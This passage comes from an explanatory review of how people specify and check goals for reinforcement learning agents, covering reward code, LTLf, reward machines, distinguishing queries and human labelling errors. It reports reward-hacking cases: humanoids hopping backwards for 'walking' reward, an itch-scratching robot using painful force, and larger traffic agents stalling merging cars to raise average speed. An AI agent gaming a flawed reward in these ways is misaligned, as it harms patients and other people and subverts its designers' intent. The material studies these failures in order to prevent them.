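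The two raters' completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores for robot arms in Meta-World (0.78), but much less for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). They agreed with each other fairly well on completion (0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54).

Of 67 agents trained on the humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards for "walking" and "crawling". So the fault lay in the benchmark's expert-written reward, and a perfect search would not have removed it. In another case, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

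Contact force is hard to see in a video. A vision-language model that scored some of the videos didn't detect when the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers discovered this only by checking the videos themselves. There were only two raters, and both helped write the paper, but outside raters would probably also judge that hopping backwards isn't walking.

Ma and colleagues had found a similar gap. They showed 20 people pairs of videos of a running humanoid. In each pair, one agent was trained on Eureka's best reward function and the other on a version that GPT-4 had revised after a person described what was wrong with the running. Most people preferred the second agent, which was slower but had a gait that looked safer and more stable.

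In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) also relied on people's judgement of trained agents. They had a language model write two reward functions, one for choosing the next subtask and one for how to carry it out. They prove that a pair like this can express preferences that a single ordinary reward function cannot, such as which subtask should follow which. Studies like these show whether people like the trained agent's behaviour, but they don't test whether anyone could have predicted it from the code.

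### Why a missed error costs more with a stronger optimiser

A mistake in a reward function does little harm if the agent never finds a way to exploit it, but more capable agents find more ways to do so. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured this by training agents on nine deliberately flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's neural network and, in some cases, the length of training, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations. They then scored the agents on the intended reward.

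In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The intended goal was to keep journey times short, but the flawed reward function favoured a high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, but agents with larger networks stopped them on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down.

An invented example shows why this increases the reward. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 11 slow to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stays where it is and the others keep their speed, the average is 300 / 11, or about 27.3. But the waiting car never arrives, so the average journey time rises sharply.

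For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse on the intended goal. In four of these cases, the drop was sudden because the agent switched to a different strategy once its network passed a certain size. The other four flaws did not have this effect. In the Atari game, for example, more capable agents played better.

These sudden changes weaken the kind of check Eureka relies on, because a reward function can pass a test with a small agent or a short training run and fail with a larger agent or a longer run. The changes are also a problem for the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Pan and colleagues found that most of their flawed rewards correlated strongly with the intended ones, and agents exploited them anyway. If the sample contains only runs in which cars merge, average speed and journey time may rank those runs in the same order. A weak agent doesn't produce the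 run that would make the two rankings differ.

Systems like Eureka search for better reward code, which adds a second optimiser on top of the one that trains the agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that, as these systems get stronger, the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour will grow unless they also receive feedback about naturalness. Its experiments did not test this prediction, but the traffic result makes it plausible. That result also suggests that people should repeat their checks when they train a more capable agent on a reward function they have already approved.

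## Asking people to judge behaviours instead of formulas

Practitioners chose better reward code when software compared the code with a ranking of recorded runs. Roy and Huang apply a similar idea to temporal logic. Their system supplies single traces, the person judges whether each one is acceptable, and the system works out an LTLf formula from those verdicts. The person never reads a formula, and doesn't have to invent examples the way participants in the second MIT experiment did when they drew paths.

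### How distinguishing queries work

The system doesn't pick these traces at random. It looks for traces on which two possible formulas disagree, and a question about such a trace is a distinguishing query. The method works as follows:

1. The person labels a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable. In most of the experiments there were ten.
2. The program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size and keeps those that agree with all the labels. This set is the version space. A formula's size is its number of operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counting as one.
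3. The smallest formula in the version space becomes the working hypothesis.
4. The program picks another formula from the set, the rival, and searches for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If no such trace exists, the two mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
5. If there is such a trace, the person judges it. Either answer contradicts the hypothesis or the rival. The program removes the loser, along with every other formula that the answer contradicts. If the hypothesis lost, the rival replaces it.
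6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

If each answer removed half of the candidates, 23 answers would be enough to pick one formula out of 5.1 million, the most the program generated in the main experiments.

### The delivery robot

For the delivery robot that must drop off each object before picking up another, the intended formula is

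```
G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver))
```

The user first accepts the trace `{pickup}, {deliver}` and rejects `{pickup, deliver}`, where both happen at the same step. When also prompted to say whether something required is missing, the user answers that a delivery should follow each pickup. The program turns this hint into `G (pickup → F deliver)` and searches first among formulas that fit it.

Later in the run, the working hypothesis is `G (pickup → F X deliver)`, which requires some delivery after every pickup, and the rival is the intended formula. The program shows the user this trace:

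```
{pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}
```

The hypothesis accepts the behaviour, but the intended formula and the user both reject it, so the program replaces the hypothesis with the intended formula. It then continues until it has ruled out every other formula, which takes 16 labels in total, or 20 without the hint.

### Results with a teacher that is always right

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, a trace could contain any combination of three propositions. The other 16 came from four simulated environments (an office, a taxi game and two layouts of DoorKey), and the program showed only traces that could occur there. When the program compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in every run.

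On average, this took 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten for unrestricted traces and 2.5 in the environments. The second figure is probably a little low, because some runs in the environments used only five labels in total, so the ten initial traces must have included repeats.

A program that knew the target formula supplied all the labels, so the results show how many correct answers the method needs, but not whether people can provide them.

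The search also relied on knowing roughly how long the answer was, because it stopped one size beyond the target. The largest targets had size 7, while the formula for the key-and-door task has size 9. One search up to size 9 generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 GB of memory. Each extra unit of size multiplied the number of formulas by roughly six to ten, so the program can't find a long specification unless someone first splits it into pieces.

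Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rivals to try first. When it used them to narrow the search, success fell to between 54% and 74%, even though every label was correct. The program widens the search only if no formula in the narrower set fits the labels, and a wrong formula often does fit. Hints in ordinary language could cause the same problem, because they also have to be translated into formulas. Roy and Huang suggest that a language model could do this, but they didn't test it. If the model turned "deliver after a pickup" into "deliver on the very next step", the program might never show the user a slower delivery.

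Restricting the traces to one environment can also hide differences between formulas. In DoorKey, the agent can't open the door without the key, so no possible trace distinguishes `¬door U key` from the shorter `F key`. The program may therefore return `F key`, which is harmless in DoorKey. But in a building with an unlocked door, the shorter formula would let the agent open the door before getting the key.

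### Starting from a description and one example

In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) asked for far fewer judgements by using the person's instruction. Their system, LTLTalk, needed up to 93 traces in the comparison with ARTEMIS, but very few on the short robot commands it was built for.

The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and steers a simulated robot through one example. The system then proposes up to five formulas that fit the example, favouring those whose parts match words in the command. For this command, the formulas included picking one red item, picking one item of any colour, picking every red item, and crossing a wet tile before picking every red item. The system showed the robot taking a green item, and the user rejected this, which ruled out "any colour". It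 then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepted this, which left only the right formula, picking one red item.

One example fits a huge number of formulas, so the system also assumes that users don't demonstrate more than they need to. It treats every shorter version of the example as a failure. Without this assumption, it found the right formula in 16 of 50 runs instead of 38. If a user picks up the item and then drives the robot home when the task doesn't require it, the system would wrongly treat stopping after the pickup as a failure.

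The 50 runs covered ten tasks, and the system asked 2.4 questions on average. Its first guess was right in only 15 runs, so the questions helped. The instruction helped more, because the system succeeded in only nine runs without it. Gavran and colleagues, like Roy and Huang, report no study with human users.

Two tasks failed every time because their formulas were larger than the system's limit. One was to get an item from each of two places, in either order. Even with a higher limit, the system returned a formula that fixed the order, apparently because that was the order in the example. The correct formula wasn't among the five candidates, so no question could lead to it. Roy and Huang avoid this problem by listing every formula up to a given size, which requires more questions. *Learning Logical Formulas from Natural Language* (2022) extends the combination of a description, demonstrations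 and questions to STL.

### What 300 random checks can establish

Once Roy and Huang's program has chosen a formula, it can test the formula on fresh random traces. The person labels each trace, and the program rejects the formula if even one label disagrees with it.

Suppose the formula is wrong about more than 1% of traces. Each random trace then has less than a 99% chance of agreeing with the person, and the chance that 300 in a row agree is less than

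```
0.99^300 ≈ 0.049
```

About 300 correct labels are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, a formula that misclassifies 1% of traces. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, so an error rate of 5% takes 60 labels and one of 0.1% takes 3,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, 300 labels would catch the formula only 26% of the time.

Many of the errors in the environments showed up only rarely. Roy and Huang ran a quicker version of their program, which stops as soon as three selected rivals all fail to produce a question. It returned 135 wrong formulas in the environments, and 300 random tests caught only 21 of them. In the office, they caught 6 of 105. With unrestricted traces, 60 tests caught all 44 wrong formulas.

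The difference comes from how the program generated the traces. In the environments, it moved the agent at random, and such an agent rarely fetches coffee in an office and then takes it to the right room. On most runs nothing relevant happens, so the right and wrong formulas give the same result. The undetected wrong formulas gave incorrect results on at most 0.2% of random runs.

Training, however, steers an agent toward whatever the specification rewards, so an error that appears in one random run in a thousand could appear in every run after training. The 1% guarantee applies only to the kind of traces that the person checked. A distinguishing query handles this problem better because the program searches for the trace that exposes a difference, however unlikely that trace is.

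People can also search for such cases deliberately. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verus-SpecGym* to score specifications of ordinary programs. For each of the 581 Codeforces programming contest problems in their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, an AI agent writes a formal specification of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. A program then runs the specification on an average of 234 test cases per problem. The specification is faithful only if it accepts every valid input and correct output and rejects every invalid input and wrong output. Many of the cases are "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Newer models would probably do better. With only the cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored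 76.6%, so about a quarter of the specifications that passed those cases also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 26% of them. Agarwal and colleagues note that even their tests can't rule out every error.

### When the person's answer is wrong

People mislabel traces too, and as with ARTEMIS, one wrong label can permanently remove the intended formula. Roy and Huang's program then continues with the remaining formulas and may finish normally with the wrong one.

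This could easily happen with the delivery robot. The simulated user rejected `{pickup, deliver}` because the rule requires the delivery to come at a later step. A person might reasonably accept the trace, thinking that the object has arrived. That answer would eliminate the intended formula before the first distinguishing query. Accepting `{pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}` by mistake would also eliminate it and leave a formula that lets the robot collect several objects at once.

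The next table gives the chance that a person makes no mistakes, assuming mistakes are independent. It uses error rates from two LTL studies by Greenman and colleagues, which were 3% for researchers and 12% for students in the first study and 27% for textbook beginners in the later one.

| Share of traces misjudged | All 16 labels for the delivery robot are right | A correct formula passes 300 random checks |
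|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |
| 1% | 85% | 5% |
| 3% | 61% | 0.01% |
| 12% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 27% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

The last column shows a serious problem for the 300-label test. If a person misjudges 3% of traces, about nine of the 300 labels will be wrong, and any one of them would cause the test to reject a correct formula. The test would need to tolerate some disagreement and would then need more labels to reach the same confidence.

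These error rates may not apply to users who compare a trace with their own wishes. The participants in the LTL studies compared a trace with a formula, so some of their mistakes came from misreading the formula. But wishes can be vague, and a user may never have considered whether a robot should be allowed to carry two objects. A question that makes the user decide is useful, as long as the user can answer "not sure". Roy and Huang allow that answer for hints but not for traces.

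Nobody appears to have measured how often people mislabel traces when they judge them against their own intent. An experimenter can count mistakes only by knowing what the person wants, so studies give participants a written rule, which they may misread. In the closest evidence, readers of structured English misjudged one timing diagram in seven, and beginners who used PICK had a 56% success rate. The right formula was always among PICK's candidates, so many of these beginners probably misjudged at least one trace.

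The mistakes may also be mostly in one direction, as they were for the larger class in the reanalysis by Siu, Leahy and Mann. If people judging their own tasks also accept bad traces too readily, the resulting formulas will tend to be too loose.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce errors from slips. At a 3% error rate, it would raise the chance of getting all 16 answers right from 61% to 96%, but the person would have to answer 48 questions instead of 16. It would do little about a misunderstanding, since the person would probably give the same wrong answer each time.

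Another option is to lower a formula's probability, rather than delete the formula, when an answer contradicts it. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, did this for a robot that learned to set a dinner table. The robot keeps a probability for each LTL formula, performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain under those probabilities, and updates them after a person judges the run. A contradicted formula keeps a very small probability, so later answers could in principle raise it again. In a study with real users, what the robot learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true specification. This is encouraging, but it isn't a labelling error rate, because it also reflects the users' demonstrations and the robot's remaining uncertainty. Shah and colleagues also assume that every verdict is correct, so the small probability doesn't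 model human mistakes.

Changing the question people are asked may work better than correcting their answers. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about what a program should do. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, but her one example also fits "blur everyone who isn't smiling". Socrates describes three people and asks her who should stay unblurred, instead of giving her a crowded photo to label. Users answered such questions 38% more accurately than they labelled examples.

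The gain could be smaller for traces, because labelling an example in those tasks required working out the correct output, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a run. GPT-4o also translates each question from logic into English, so a mistranslation could lead the user to the wrong answer. Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible because the questions use a small, fixed vocabulary. For the key-and-door task, the question might be whether the agent may open the door before it has the key, with the answers "always", "never" and "only if it fetches the key later". A user who chose "never" would rule out the faulty formula without interpreting a trace.

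## What each formal language can express and how hard it is to check

Roy and Huang's program can find a trace that separates two LTLf formulas because LTLf is a limited language, but no program can do the same for every pair of reward functions written in Python. In general, the more tasks a language covers, the harder it is for software to compare two specifications in it, though the effect on human readers is less predictable.

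### Five languages, from least to most expressive

| Language | A task it can express but the language above it can't |
|---|---|
| Templates for "visit X" and "avoid Y" | – |
| LTLf | Keep the door shut until you have the key |
| Reward machine | Have the light on at every second step, and on or off in between |
| Pushdown reward machine | Return exactly as many boxes as you took |
| Program with memory | Walk a route, then walk it again in the same order |

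For its simplest commands, Schön and colleagues' translator needs four questions, which amount to two templates, one for visiting a place and one for avoiding it. Neither template can express order, so the key-and-door instruction would become `F key ∧ F door ∧ G ¬lava`. A longer list of templates could include order, but any fixed list leaves out some LTLf formulas, because LTLf operators can be nested to any depth.

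LTLf can't keep track of odd and even steps. The blinking-light formula works because the light goes off at every other step, which marks the position in the cycle. If the light may also stay on at those steps, the trace no longer marks the position, and no LTLf formula can express the rule that the light must be on at every other step. A reward machine needs only two states to express it, one for odd steps and one for even. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi list similar tasks, such as finishing after an even number of steps, and propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf and can express everything a finite automaton can.

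Software can turn any LTLf formula into a reward machine. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this for LTLf, LDLf and several other languages, so that one learning algorithm works for all of them.

A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose one with ten states has to check that an agent returns as many boxes as it took. The agent may take zero to ten boxes, so there are eleven possible counts, and at least two must leave the machine in the same state. If these are three and seven, the machine treats both runs the same way from then on, so if it accepts three returns after three boxes, it also wrongly accepts three returns after seven.

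Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, remove this limit by adding a stack, a pile of symbols in which the machine can see and remove only the top one. For the box task, five rules are enough:

```
took a box                            -> add a token
returned a box, token on the stack    -> remove a token
returned a box, stack empty           -> end, reward 0
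finished, stack empty                 -> end, reward 1
finished, token on the stack          -> end, reward 0
```

In practice, every training run has a time limit. An agent can't take more than 200 boxes in 200 steps, so a reward machine with a few hundred states would also work. But for some tasks, the finite version would be impractically large. In one of Varricchione and colleagues' mazes, the agent must find a treasure and return by the same path in reverse. Their machine has four states and a stack of directions. Without the stack, it would need a separate state for each possible path, and four directions allow about a trillion paths of 20 steps.

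The stack also gives the agent more information to process, which can make learning harder. Agents that saw only the top symbol learned mazes of up to 20 by 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack learned only the 5-by-5 maze. The top symbol is enough in the mazes because it determines the next move. In another task, agents had to order the right amount of soap for up to five stains, and only the agent that saw the whole stack learned to do it perfectly.

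A stack returns its symbols in reverse order, so it can't check whether an agent has repeated a route in the original order. A program can check this by storing the moves in a list and reading them from the start. A machine with two unlimited counters can also do this, since two counters are enough to simulate any program.

Reward code belongs in the last row of the table only if it has memory, as it does in Wang and colleagues' interface. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward based only on the current state and action can't express "go to t, then come back". The agent may need to move in opposite directions from the same position, depending on whether it has already been to t.

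### Preferences, probabilities and measurements

The table orders the languages by what they can express about which runs count as success. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) instead compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. By this standard, the languages can't be placed in a single order from least to most expressive.

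An LTL formula scores every run 0 or 1, so it cannot rank all three outcomes when an agent might open the door in 10 steps, in 50 steps or never. A reward machine can rank them because discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one.

For runs that never end, LTL can also express rankings that reward machines can't. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The first takes it straight to the goal half the time and otherwise traps it forever. The second puts it in a state where it has a small chance of reaching the goal at each step. The formula `F goal` ranks the second action higher because it is certain to reach the goal eventually, but a discounted reward can rank the first higher. If each step at the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the chance per step is one in a thousand, the first action is worth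 49.5 and the second only 8.9.

A person could therefore approve a correct formula and still get an agent trained to take the gamble. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a proof that, in an unknown environment, some formulas about endless runs have no equivalent discounted reward. A fixed time limit on the task removes the problem, because the system can then give a reward of 1 at the end of every run that satisfies the formula.

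Even a program can't express every objective if it scores one run at a time. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting an outcome to happen with at least a certain probability, without caring whether it happens more often than that. Any score that rewards the outcome also rewards making it more likely.

A program can usually express graded preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a standard theorem that a numerical score can represent a person's preferences between uncertain outcomes if those preferences meet four consistency conditions. The reward for each step is then the change in the score, but computing it may require remembering the whole run. The paper adds a fifth condition, about how preferences between two runs change when the same step is added before both. If the preferences also meet this condition, the reward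 can be computed from the latest step alone.

Subramani and colleagues treat STL, which can specify numerical distances and times, as equivalent to LTL when the environment is finite and time moves in steps. For example, if each step takes a second, `F[0,60] (door_angle > 60)` becomes "the door is open now, or at the next step, or at the one after", and so on for 61 terms. The 60-degree threshold moves into the definition of *door is open*. The translation loses STL's measure of how narrowly a run succeeds.

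### How hard it is for software to compare specifications

| Comparison | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two reward machines | Fast |
| Two LTLf formulas | PSPACE-complete: usually fast for short formulas, possibly very slow for long ones |
| Two deterministic pushdown automata | Possible in principle, with no practical guarantee on the time |
| Two programs | Undecidable: no method works for every pair |

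To compare a translated reward machine with a reference machine, software runs them side by side and tries every possible set of labels at each step until it finds no new pairs of states. Two machines with ten states each have at most 100 such pairs. If the rewards ever differ, the software has found a trace that shows the difference; otherwise, the translation always gives the same rewards as the reference.

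Two LTLf formulas A and B differ if some trace satisfies `(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)`, so comparing them is a satisfiability problem. De Giacomo and Vardi show why such problems can be hard. A single formula can describe a whole planning puzzle, including its starting position, the effects of every move and the goal, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could check every formula quickly could therefore also quickly tell whether any such puzzle is solvable. LTLf satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be checked using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but the known methods can take exponential time. This rarely matters for formulas as short as the ones in most robot commands, so benchmarks can score translations by checking equivalence.

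Reward machines are more expressive than LTLf but easier to compare, because the difficulty depends on the size of the input and a formula can be far shorter than its machine. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, though Camacho and colleagues note that conversion tools work well in practice. Combining rules also multiplies states, so five rules that need four states each can produce a machine with 1,024 states.

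A more expressive language isn't always harder to check. LDLf is more expressive than LTLf, but satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both, as Smith and Vardi (2021) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. They extend LDLf by allowing small automata inside formulas.

Géraud Sénizergues proved that a method exists for deciding whether two deterministic pushdown automata are equivalent, but the known upper bound on its running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the size of the automata. No such method can exist for programs in general. A reward function written as a program could run any computation before returning a reward, so a method that always worked would have to determine whether that computation ever finishes.

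Some pairs of programs can be compared even though program equivalence is undecidable in general. The reward code for the key-and-door task, for example, has only four stages, and software could convert it into a reward machine. But most comparisons of reward code rely on test runs, which can miss a difference. Equality is also too strict a standard, since two functions can give different rewards and still favour the same behaviour. This is why systems like Eureka train agents and score the results instead of comparing the code with a reference.

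### People don't find languages hard in the same order

LTLf is one of the least expressive languages in the table, yet people often misread its short formulas. Finite traces can also change what a formula means. Over infinite traces, `G F charger` means "keep going back to the charger". De Giacomo and Vardi show that over finite traces it requires only that the agent be at the charger at the last step. `F G charger`, which looks like "eventually stay at the charger", means the same over finite traces, so an agent that visits the charger only once, at the last step, satisfies both formulas.

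A correct reward machine can look wrong. Camacho and colleagues give an example in which the task is to take coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. They add potential-based shaping to speed up learning, and the resulting machine gives a reward of 0.9 for stepping on a decoration at the start and 1 for stepping on one after getting the coffee. A careful reader would probably reject this machine, even though delivering the coffee is still best because the shaping adds the same 0.9 to the discounted total of every run.

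The opposite can also happen, because a correct formula may not determine the reward. In Camacho and colleagues' method, the agent receives a reward at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula, so the key-and-door formula would keep rewarding the agent after the door opened until the run ended. Their coffee formula has an extra condition to stop the agent from collecting the reward twice. A reader who compared the formula with the instruction would have no reason to expect that condition, or to notice if it were missing.

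A more expressive language can also make a specification shorter. The pushdown machine for the boxes has five rules, while a reward machine that handles up to ten boxes needs 11 states just for counting. Most people would probably find the five rules easier to follow, though nobody appears to have tested this. The rules still have a loophole, because an agent that takes no boxes and finishes immediately has returned as many as it took and so earns the full reward.

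Length is also an unreliable guide to how hard a specification is to check, since more complex specifications made no significant difference in the first capture-the-flag experiment. A person can test a long program without reading it, for example by running the box program on "take nothing, finish" and seeing that it gives a reward of 1.

### What happens to the part that doesn't fit

When a language can't express part of an instruction, a translator may leave that part out. With only "visit" and "avoid" templates, the translation loses the order of key and door but is still a syntactically valid formula. For the four delivery-robot commands that the question list couldn't express, the translator still returned a formula, which had to be wrong.

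The translator may instead move the missing part into a proposition. One of Camacho and colleagues' example instructions is to collect gems until the bag is full and then deliver them to the shed. LTLf can't count without a limit, but it doesn't have to:

```
G (bag_full → F gems_delivered)
```

The code for *bag_full* now does the counting. If the bag holds five gems and the code tests for ten, *bag_full* is never true. The agent then satisfies the formula without delivering anything, and neither a careful reader nor an equivalence test would find a mistake in the formula.

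Camacho and colleagues' definition limits how much of a task a proposition can hide, because the labelling function takes only one step at a time as input. It can label the bag as full only if the state records how many gems are in it. If a system lets labelling code keep its own memory, a single proposition can hide the whole task. The formula `F task_done` is then a correct translation of every instruction, but a reader can't tell from it what the task requires.

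At the other extreme, each proposition in Subramani and colleagues' proofs stands for one specific transition, such as moving from one exact state to another by one exact action. This leaves no room for a hidden error, but a formula for "never step on lava" would have to list every transition that ends on lava, and nobody could check it by reading it.

More expressive languages also depend on their propositions. In Varricchione and colleagues' maze, the label *up* means that the agent chose to go up, whether or not it moved. If a wall blocks the agent, the machine still adds *up* to the stack, so on the way back the agent has to go down at that point, which may take it off its original path. A trained agent can avoid this by never walking into walls, but the specification still doesn't mean quite the same thing as "retrace your path".

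An error can be easier to find in a proposition than in the formula, because people can check the proposition's labels against pictures. But a person who has just approved the formula may assume the specification is correct and not check the labels. In *RM-VLM*, the window labels were poor even though the reward machine was correct.

### Restricting the language or testing the program

The best argument for a restricted language is that software can find every real difference between two candidate specifications and produce an example for a person to judge. A restricted language also rules out some mistakes. For example, a plain formula can't give an agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, because it contains no reward values.

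Jothimurugan and colleagues make the related point that reward code mixes what the agent should achieve with what will help it learn. Someone checking the code has to separate the two, whereas a logical formula contains only the goal.

The best argument for an expressive language is that people want unusual things. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games into small programs by hand. Of the 126 different building blocks in these programs, 63 appeared only once. A template list based on the reused ones could therefore have failed on as many as 63 of the 98 games, even though the five most common building blocks made up 47.5% of all uses. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that even their purpose-built language probably lost some details.

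Tests that start from raw states or video can cover the whole system, including the labelling code. Tests on traces such as `{door}, {door, key}` don't check the labelling code, because they assume that the labels are right. This is a reason to test restricted specifications, as well as programs, from raw states or video. Even then, training may lead the agent to a run that nobody thought to test.

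For tasks that a small reward machine can express, a restricted language seems the better choice, provided that the translator can refuse an instruction that doesn't fit. If it substitutes the nearest legal formula instead, the user won't be alerted that part of the instruction is missing. Tasks such as walking naturally or handling objects gently need reward code, because success at them is a matter of degree.

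Many tasks contain both kinds of requirement, and a designer can split them between specifications. The goal and the bans can go in LTLf, where software can compare the candidate formulas. The bonuses that speed up learning can go in potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy. A person would then have to check the formula and its propositions, but not the bonuses.
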